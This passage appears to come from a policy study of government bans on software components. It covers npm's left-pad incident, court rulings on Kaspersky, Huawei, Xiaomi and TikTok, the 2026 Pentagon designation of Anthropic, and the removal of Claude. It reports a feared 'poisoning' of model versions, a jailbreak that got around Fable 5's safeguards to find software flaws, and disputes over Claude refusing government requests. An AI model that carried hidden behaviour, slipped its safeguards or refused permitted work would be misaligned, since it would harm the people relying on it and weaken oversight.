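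Defenders of such bans can argue that stray copies hardly matter because nearly everyone gets code from the same few places. GitHub hosts a large part of the world's open-source projects and owns npm, the main registry (public collection of packages) for JavaScript. American organizations also run PyPI, the registry for Python, and Maven Central. Package managers fetch from these registries by default, so most developers would never look elsewhere. Tornado Cash lost most of its activity even though no one changed its contracts.

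An incident in 2016 showed how strong this chokepoint is. A programmer who had quarrelled with npm withdrew his packages from the registry, including left-pad, 11 lines of code that added spaces or other characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, mostly indirectly, and their builds began to fail. Deleting a package therefore stops new copies and also alerts developers that they had the component. But the damage was so wide that npm restored left-pad within hours. A government that ordered the deletion of fast-glob would face the same disruption, including in its own systems.

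The Tornado Cash figures are also a poor guide to ordinary packages. A mixer becomes less useful as people leave it, but a package for finding files works equally well however many people use it. Deleting that package from npm would not remove it from finished products that already contain it, and companies that keep their own copies of packages might not notice the deletion. Foreign mirrors, which copy whole registries, would probably still have it, and a fork could return to npm under a new name.

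Hosts may also drop a ban or decline to impose one. Google's code-hosting site once refused projects under the AGPL. Asay (2008) called this policy a betrayal of open-source principles in *Google's Festering Problem with the AGPL*. Developers could host their projects elsewhere, and Google dropped the rule in 2010. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, still supplies Log4j versions with the Log4Shell flaw because the repository almost never deletes a published version. That policy keeps builds from breaking when a package is removed, as happened with left-pad, but it also keeps dangerous code easy to get.

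The effect of pressuring sites that host code depends on the government's goal. Pressure does little to keep useful code from a capable opponent, who needs only one copy and can keep it, as with PGP in the 1990s. The same is true of open-weight AI models. If the government wants fewer people at home to start using a piece of software, pressuring a few hosts may well be enough.

If a government fears a maintainer's future updates, a fork can solve the problem. Volunteers or a government agency could copy fast-glob, check the code and maintain it, and npm could point the old name to the new version. Builds would keep working, and fast-glob's Russian maintainer would lose his access. Officials would still count the same code in all 30 defence projects, much as Germany's plan leaves Huawei radios on the towers, controlled by another company's software. The fork would need a maintainer for as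 long as anyone used it, and fast-glob has had only one.

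## Court challenges to bans on a named supplier

Most component bans, unlike the Tornado Cash sanctions, name a company, which owns its products and can pay lawyers. Kaspersky and Huawei both sued the US government and lost. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, won in 2021. In 2026 two federal courts gave conflicting rulings on whether the Pentagon could treat Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, as a supply chain risk.

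### Grounds for a challenge

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. A supplier can use this rule only against a statute. A law that names a company singles it out, so these cases depend on whether the ban is a punishment. Judges compare the ban with historical punishments such as banishment, ask whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and look for signs that Congress meant to punish.

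Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must normally give notice and a hearing before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Damage to a company's reputation triggers this protection only if the company also loses a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts, a rule known as "stigma-plus". The hearing can be as simple as an exchange of letters, and in an emergency it can come after the ban.

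A company can also argue that an agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it, the argument that won the case for the Tornado Cash users. Or it can argue that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because the agency's reasons contradict its own evidence. Judges are supposed to defer to agencies on this second argument, especially when national security is involved.

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for what it says. A retaliation claim concerns the government's motive, whereas Daniel Bernstein had argued that the encryption rules restricted speech directly. The company must show that the measure would deter an ordinary speaker and that the company's speech was a substantial reason for it. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same measure without that speech.

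### Kaspersky, Huawei and Xiaomi

In November 2018 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected Kaspersky's claim that the statutory ban on its products was a bill of attainder. The judges found that Congress was protecting federal computers from a risk, and that losing one customer is not comparable to banishment. Congress did not have to prove wrongdoing or choose the narrowest remedy. The court did not decide whether the 2017 directive was lawful, because Kaspersky had no standing to challenge it. The statute already barred more than the directive did, so cancelling the directive would not have won the company any sales.

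A federal judge in Texas reasoned similarly in February 2020 when he rejected Huawei's challenge to Section 889. He found that Huawei could still sell to private customers and that Congress may decide how the government spends its money. In June 2021 the Fifth Circuit upheld an FCC rule that stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on equipment from companies the FCC considered a security threat. It held that the FCC could consider national security when deciding what the subsidies should buy, and that the agency had adequately explained its rule. It also rejected Huawei's procedural objections.

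In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies", and under a presidential order Americans would have had to stop investing in it. The Pentagon's main evidence was that Xiaomi invested in 5G and AI and that its founder had received a state award for entrepreneurs. In March a federal judge in Washington suspended the investment ban because those facts did not show the link to China's military or government that the law required. The Pentagon took Xiaomi off the list in May.

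A company can also win its case and stay on the list. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the earlier of the two final rulings on Anthropic, describes a case that the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days before. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on its current list of Chinese military companies. The listing hurt Hesai's reputation and barred it from some contracts. The judges held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai answer the unclassified evidence before listing it. But they found only procedural errors, so they sent the decision back without cancelling it.

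### TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app's American business by 19 January 2025. App stores and hosting companies would owe up to $5,000 per user if they kept distributing or updating the app. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the law affected their speech as well as the company's business.

On 17 January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld, with no dissents, the law banning TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but treated the law as aimed at ByteDance's control of the app and not at what people said on it. Such a law must serve an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The justices accepted that keeping Americans' data from China was such an interest.

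TikTok went offline for less than a day. On 20 January President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and then extended the pause several times. The department assured Apple, Google and others that they would not be liable. The ban had survived every legal challenge but had almost no effect for a year, although the threat of enforcement probably helped bring about a sale.

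In January 2026 ByteDance transferred TikTok's American app to a joint venture led by Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. The venture still uses ByteDance's recommendation software under licence and retrains it on American data. Critics doubt that this arrangement separates the app from ByteDance as the law intended.

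### The measures against Anthropic

The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law.

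On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he made formal determinations under two statutes that work differently:

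| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon and the military services | The head of any federal executive agency |
| What it covers | National security systems | The agency's information technology more broadly |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice required | Notice and 30 days to reply, unless the matter is urgent |
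| Where the supplier sues | District court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Section 4713 comes from the same 2018 act as the orders against Acronis and DeepSeek, but it lets an agency head act without a recommendation from the interagency council. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains the direct route to the appeals court. Because the routes were separate, Anthropic had to sue twice on 9 March over essentially one dispute. Anthropic's (2026) appeals court petition raised every ground described above except attainder, which did not apply because Congress had passed no law against the company.

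### Trust and control

Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page memo behind the designation. He warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought the Department had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic replied that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Department's systems, and that the Department and its cloud providers test each new version before installing it. The government offered no evidence against this.

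It then relied on a different danger, that Anthropic could "poison" a future version by hiding unwanted behaviour in it before delivery. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, but argued that the Department "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". It cited the company's statements to the press, an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and an incident in 2025 when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

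The worry about poisoning is plausible, because nobody can read a model's parameters as a programmer reads code, and testers can check only the situations they think of. But the Department decides when to install a new version, so it could decline one it did not trust.

The government's argument about control doesn't depend on sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, argued that a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

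Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular operation, accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and had offered to help the Department move to another supplier. So both sides agreed that the Department could stop buying Claude, but they disagreed about whether it could also declare the company a security risk and make others stop.

### The ruling in California

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked all three measures before her: the President's instruction, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

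On retaliation, the government argued that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had kept quiet. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because the two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the Department calling them a security risk, and the concern first appeared after the dispute became public. Michael also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo as a reason the risk had grown. The government usually has more freedom to react to speech by its contractors and employees than to speech by others. Lin held that this leeway did not apply, because the measures went well beyond ending a contract, and that the government would have lost even if it had applied.

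On process, the judge found that Anthropic learned the reasons for its designation only after it sued. She also found that the government had shown no emergency that would excuse the delay, and that an earlier exchange could have cleared up the mistake about Anthropic's access to deployed models.

She also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute. She read section 3252 as covering covert acts by an adversary, such as planting malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires. He told Congress that no milder measure was available but did not discuss any, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

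Lin also called the reasoning arbitrary. The memo was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April the White House was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

The government won on some points. Lin rejected the claim that the President had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority and held that several agencies had taken only interim steps. She also wrote that the Department remained free to choose another supplier.

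### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under section 4713, and the government did better there from the start. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the exclusion. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of military AI purchases during a war. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Department reconsidered and reaffirmed the exclusion on 3 June, and that Anthropic filed a second petition in case the first no longer covered the decision.

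In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Department "had ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the statute covered.

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority's reasons concerned what Claude does more than what Anthropic might secretly do to it. Limits that Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disputed whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a continuing operation abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Katsas worried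 that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it a "fundamental black box".

The majority found that the Department had acted over a contract term it considered essential and had not retaliated against Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. It left the President and the Secretary of War to weigh the risks.

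Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "supply chain risk". In May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness.

The difference between the statutes explains part of the conflict with Lin's ruling. A stubborn American supplier fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". Lin was also considering Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic, which influenced how she read the designation. The courts interpreted the same events differently as well. Lin treated the CDC refusals as an early problem with the commercial version of Claude that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix, and found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the two limits in the Pentagon's contract. The majority in Washington treated built-in limits as part of the danger.

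The majority's reading could apply far beyond AI. If a limit that a supplier openly builds into its product can be a supply chain risk, a drone maker whose software blocks flights near airports might qualify too. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief on Anthropic's side, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) to the uncertainty this creates for contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own record points to other kinds of threat. The majority's best answer is probably that a refusal in the middle of an operation does the same damage whatever the supplier's motive. That explains why a buyer would want a different product, but it explains less clearly why the buyer would need a law about sabotage to get one.

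### What remains in force

The exclusion under section 4713 stands, so neither the Department nor its contractors may build Claude into the Department's systems. The other measures have been on hold since Lin's order in March. In August she said she would issue a separate order to cancel the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider ban, and to permanently stop agencies from carrying out the President's instruction. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause.

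On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary with all its active judges. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). But three cases are a small sample, and courts grant few such requests.

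### The buyer's own contracts

Courts have tended to accept the government's choice of its own suppliers and to scrutinize measures that reach beyond its own contracts more closely. Kaspersky and Huawei lost their challenges to restrictions on federal purchases and subsidies. Xiaomi and the Tornado Cash users won theirs against rules limiting what private people could invest in or use. Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic restricted private business the most, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it.

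The TikTok law is the obvious exception, because the Supreme Court upheld it even though it reached almost everyone in the country. The Court examined it more closely than other courts had examined purchasing rules, but Congress had passed the law, and TikTok's owner could avoid the ban by selling the app. The Pentagon, by contrast, had relied on little evidence to list Xiaomi. Section 889 also fits imperfectly, since it governs which cameras contractors use in their own offices. A federal court in Texas upheld it as a condition that a company can avoid by giving up federal work.

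Judge Lin struck down the section 3252 designation even though it covered only the Pentagon's purchases for national security systems. She objected mostly to the label and the motive behind it. Hesai won its right to a hearing because the government had combined a damaging label with the loss of contracts. The government seems more likely to lose in court when it publicly calls a supplier dangerous than when it simply buys from someone else.

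Buying from another supplier still leaves gaps. The Department told Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, since its model could return inside another company's product. Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention this problem and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf products and apply only after the government has formally barred the company.

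## Removing a hosted AI model: Claude at the Pentagon

While the courts considered the exclusion, the Department of War was already taking Claude out of its systems. The Department had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons because it thought Claude or the law was not ready for them. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official objected that nobody could say exactly what fell into those two categories, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use or have Claude unexpectedly block one. The official added that dropping Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement", which ended up taking just over seven months.

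### Where Claude was

The Department mainly used Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies that had been available to it since March 2025. Anthropic's partners hosted the model, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no access to the installed copies. Anthropic therefore could not have cut off the Pentagon the way Kaspersky cut off its American customers, and the Department and the companies that ran its systems had to remove the model. When the dispute broke out, no other AI company had a model on the Department's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

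The best-known of those systems is Maven, supplied by the data-analysis company Palantir. It combines data from many sources to help the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The military used Claude mainly to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and commanders were using it in the war on Iran. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that developers had also used Claude to build several of Maven's prompts and workflows. One of them expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the software as well as change the model (Reuters, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*).

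Other contractors sold the government products that call Claude, and their programmers used Claude to write software. The maker of a product that calls Claude can switch the product to another model. Code that Claude helped write is harder to deal with, because once a programmer has saved it, it looks like any other code, and a software bill of materials has no field for the tool that drafted it.

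### What it takes to swap one model for another

Many civilian agencies dropped Claude within a week. On 27 February, the day of the President's instruction, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, told agencies that it was suspending Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal staff. The Department of Homeland Security planned firewall blocks, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. GSA was also quick to restore access, announcing on 3 April, a day after Judge Lin's order took effect, that it was bringing Anthropic's technology back.

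These agencies mostly seem to have been removing a chat assistant. The Pentagon had to replace Claude while fighting a war, and the first difficulty was getting a rival model onto its classified networks. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the Department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

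Engineers also have to adapt the prompts, the written instructions given to a model. Suppose a workflow has Claude list the vehicles in 500 field reports a day, with their coordinates formatted for a mapping program. A new model might put latitude and longitude in a different order, or guess a missing coordinate where Claude left a blank. The mapping program might then stop or show a vehicle in the wrong place. So someone has to run old reports through the new model, compare its results with Claude's and rewrite the prompt, then repeat the process for every other workflow.

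The Department and its cloud providers tested a new version of Claude by giving it prompts that imitated real tasks and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. A rival's model presumably has to pass similar tests, and it needs security approval before anyone can use it on a classified network. Kahn, an expert quoted in Scientific American, called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

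The people who use the model also have to adjust. Operators who have worked with Claude for months learn which mistakes it tends to make, and a new model makes different ones. Suppose Claude and its replacement each misread 20 of the 500 reports, but only five of those reports are the same. The two models would have the same accuracy on a test, but analysts who double-checked only the reports Claude misreads would catch five of the new model's mistakes and miss 15.

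### The deadline moves

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February gave the Department six months, until 27 August. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then sent commanders a memo that gave them 180 days. Press reports date the memo 6 March, which would make the new deadline 2 September, but the court dates it 5 March. Davies wanted Claude removed first from systems for critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence.

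Only Davies could grant an exemption. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that she would do so in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and that the unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. The systems she wanted cleared first were therefore also the most likely to qualify. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected a flurry of requests. The Department has not published how many it received or granted.

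On 2 April Davies reissued the memo and restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) compared the two versions and found them almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin's order blocking one of the two designations also took effect on 2 April, which probably explains the change. Her order allowed the Department to switch suppliers, so it could continue the removal as long as it had a lawful basis.

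The instruction moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force took seven weeks after the second memo to issue its own order, on 21 May, although the order was less than a page long. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory, which runs much of the service's research, sent a notice to its contractors. The laboratory asked them to find every use of Anthropic's products, report back by 1 August and finish removing the products by 1 September, so that it would have time for paperwork before the Department's own deadline.

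By 9 July, 98 of the 180 days had passed. A contractor that first heard from the laboratory that day had 23 days to search and 54 to finish. Some contractors had heard earlier. The March memo had told contracting officers to notify contractors within 30 days. If the same limit applied from the date of the second memo, the 9 July notice was more than two months late.

### What contractors had to remove

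The ban on contractors' use of Claude changed several times, and the narrowest version came from the government's own lawyers.

| Date | Who | What contractors had to give up |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth | Any commercial activity with Anthropic |
| Early March | Davies | Anthropic's products in work on Department contracts |
| March, in court | Justice Department | Anthropic as a formal subcontractor on a Department contract |
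| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory | All of Anthropic's products and services in their systems |

Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told Judge Lin that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, including other federal agencies, despite the designation under section 3252, the law on national security systems. It said they could even use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for one of the Department of War's national security systems. The Department of War could forbid that too, but only under some other power.

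The concession about coding makes sense for enforcement, since nobody could inspect finished software and pick out the lines that Claude drafted. It fits less well with the danger the government described in court. If Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude, one obvious way to do damage would be to have it write software with hidden flaws. The Department could answer that programmers review and test such code before they deliver it, but the Department also tests Claude before installing it.

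The Justice Department's assurances also did not cover the other designation, under section 4713, which remains in force. A contractor reading the laboratory's notice in July would have had trouble telling whether its programmers could keep using Claude, so the cautious choice was to stop.

Many companies did more than the lawyers said they had to. Within days of the announcement, ten defence companies backed by one investment firm, J2 Ventures, stopped using Claude for defence work and began replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to the military. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about dealing with it. Judge Lin pointed out that the Department could have enforced Hegseth's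 ban by quietly declining to hire companies that ignored it. A company that depends on military contracts would not want to take that risk.

### Ninety per cent, then all of it

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said about 90 per cent of the move was complete. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or workloads. The last tenth could be a few forgotten tools or the systems hardest to change.

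The Department had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products by 5 October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites the BBC. That was about a week after the last deadline. The report attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. It put the delay at about two months, but 5 October was less than six weeks after the first deadline of 27 August. The earlier date for Maven comes only from Michael, who had an interest in reporting quick progress.

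Outsiders can't check these claims. Security companies caught Kaspersky software on government networks because it contacted servers on the public internet. A model on a closed military network sends out no such traffic, so the only evidence of its removal is the Department's own statements.

Even less is known about contractors. The March memo required them to certify full compliance by the deadline, and the laboratory collected their reports through an online form. The Department has not published how many replied or what they found. A company can easily list its own subscriptions to Claude, but it may not know which model runs inside software it buys. Turner also doubted that contractors could show that their products contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

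The Department may also have started using a newer Anthropic model while it was removing the old ones. News reports cited by Judge Lin said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, began using Mythos in April. It is not public whether the agency had an exemption or whether it had stopped using the model by October.

### Why it worked, and why it took until October

The Department had advantages that most governments lack when they try to remove a component. It had to remove one company's products, and nobody was selling them under another name. It owned or paid for the systems, it could threaten to stop doing business with contractors, and only one official could grant exemptions. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Much of Claude's military use also passed through a few cloud providers and Palantir, so one change at Palantir could affect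 everyone who used Maven.

The Department could also get other good models. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon soon after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. By the end of August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI portal for its staff (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Department had little to remove from that portal, which runs on unclassified systems, because it and Anthropic had fallen out while negotiating Claude's place on it.

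But a contract with OpenAI did not put its model on a classified network. The Department had relied on Claude alone there, which Michael called a mistake regardless of one's view of Anthropic, since any supplier might fall behind. Installing, testing and approving replacements seems to have taken most of the spring. Slow distribution of the memos also caused delay. If the Air Force had passed on the April memo within a week, its contractors could have had another six weeks to search. The two court cases may also have slowed some companies, because one that spent money removing Claude in June might have had to put it back after a ruling in August.

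Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. If so, they were probably comparing new rivals with an older Claude, because Claude Gov does not change after delivery and the Department had little reason to install a new version after February. At the conference where Michael spoke, another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes work that took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not be connected to email or used to build agents, more than its models.

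Nobody has published what the removal cost. Palantir's Maven contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, but that is the price of the whole platform, so it is a poor guide to the cost of changing its model.

### A June order to the developer

In June 2026 the government used a much faster method against two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order came from the Commerce Department, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to switch off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.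 ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the models were offline by shortly after midnight.

The order covered only foreigners, but Americans lost the models too, much as most American users of Netscape's browser in the 1990s got the weak encryption meant for export. An AI company usually knows a customer's email address and payment card, but neither proves nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls that check nationality.

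Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone find software flaws. It said that the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to reduce the danger. But this is Anthropic's account. The government has not published the letter, and officials may have known more than they told the company.

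Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with technical evidence. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

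The June order needed no inventories, contractor certifications or waivers, because Anthropic could shut off the service itself. The same order could not have removed the copies of Claude installed on the Pentagon's classified networks. The order was also much harder on customers than the Pentagon's deadlines were on commanders. Kaspersky's users had 101 days' warning before their updates stopped, while a company that had built Fable 5 into its product had at most one evening. The company could fall back on an older Claude model, which the order did not affect, but it would have had to rewrite and retest its prompts.

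## Restricting open-weight AI models: the case of Chinese models

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because customers used the model through servers that Anthropic or its partners ran. Alibaba cannot withdraw the copies of Qwen that people have downloaded. Governments have still restricted Chinese models, though so far mostly on their own systems.

A downloaded model consists mainly of large files of numbers, called weights, that the developer set during training. The user runs separate software that uses the weights to predict what should follow the user's text. This requires no contact with the developer. Alibaba could delete its files from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but downloaded copies would remain, and many open-weight licences never expire. DeepSeek released its best-known model, R1, under the permissive MIT licence.

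Open weights have one advantage for a government that distrusts the developer, because Alibaba cannot alter downloaded copies of its models the way Kaspersky could alter the program on its customers' computers.

### How one model becomes another

A company that wants a model to answer complaints usually fine-tunes an existing one rather than training its own from scratch. It continues the model's training with its own examples, perhaps a few thousand old complaints and good replies to them, which changes many of the weights slightly. Some companies leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on, called an adapter, which may have one per cent as many weights. The adapter works only with the original model, but its maker can distribute it separately under any name.

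Quantization stores each of a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough to run on a powerful desktop computer. Merging combines models of the same structure, in the simplest case by averaging their parameters. Averaging normally works only if the models share an ancestor, so a model merged with a Qwen derivative is probably a Qwen derivative itself.

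In distillation, the maker of a "student" model asks a "teacher" model many questions and trains the student on the answers, without copying the teacher's weights. The two models can have different structures and come from different countries. DeepSeek, for example, has published versions of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, that it trained on answers from its own R1 model.

Fine-tuning, quantizing or merging a model changes its files, so a search for the original file's hash, the fingerprint that a software bill of materials records, would find only exact copies.

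### Cursor, Airbnb and the Federal Register

Reuters described several American companies' use of Chinese models in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor and now belongs to SpaceX, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, and a co-founder of the delivery company DoorDash has said that an internal system sends some of its tasks to Kimi. The House inquiry that wrote to Airbnb in April also wrote to Anysphere and DoorDash.

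Some of these models would be harder to remove than others. DoorDash's system already chooses where to send each task, so the company may only have to change the routing. Airbnb would have to rewrite and retest its prompts, much as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. Anysphere would have the most difficulty because it built its own model on Kimi. It would have to choose another base model and repeat its training, and the result might be worse. The Qwen search tool on the Federal Register website was easy to remove because nothing else depended on it.

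Nobody has a reliable figure for the market share of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models, the three most used in October 2026 were all Chinese. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Its customers probably care more about low prices than most, and its figures exclude direct purchases from companies such as OpenAI. Qwen's download count overstates its use. Price seems to be the main attraction of Chinese models, which cost less than those of OpenAI and Anthropic and do many jobs well enough.

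### Risks of the app and risks of the weights

What a Chinese developer can do to an American user depends on who runs the model.

| Who runs the model | Who receives the prompts | Who can change or stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese developer, through its app or service | The developer | The developer |
| An American cloud provider | The provider | The provider |
| The company that uses it | Nobody else | The company |

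Airbnb told Reuters that it accesses the few Chinese models it uses only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. If that is accurate, the fear that customers' messages will end up on a server in China does not apply to Airbnb.

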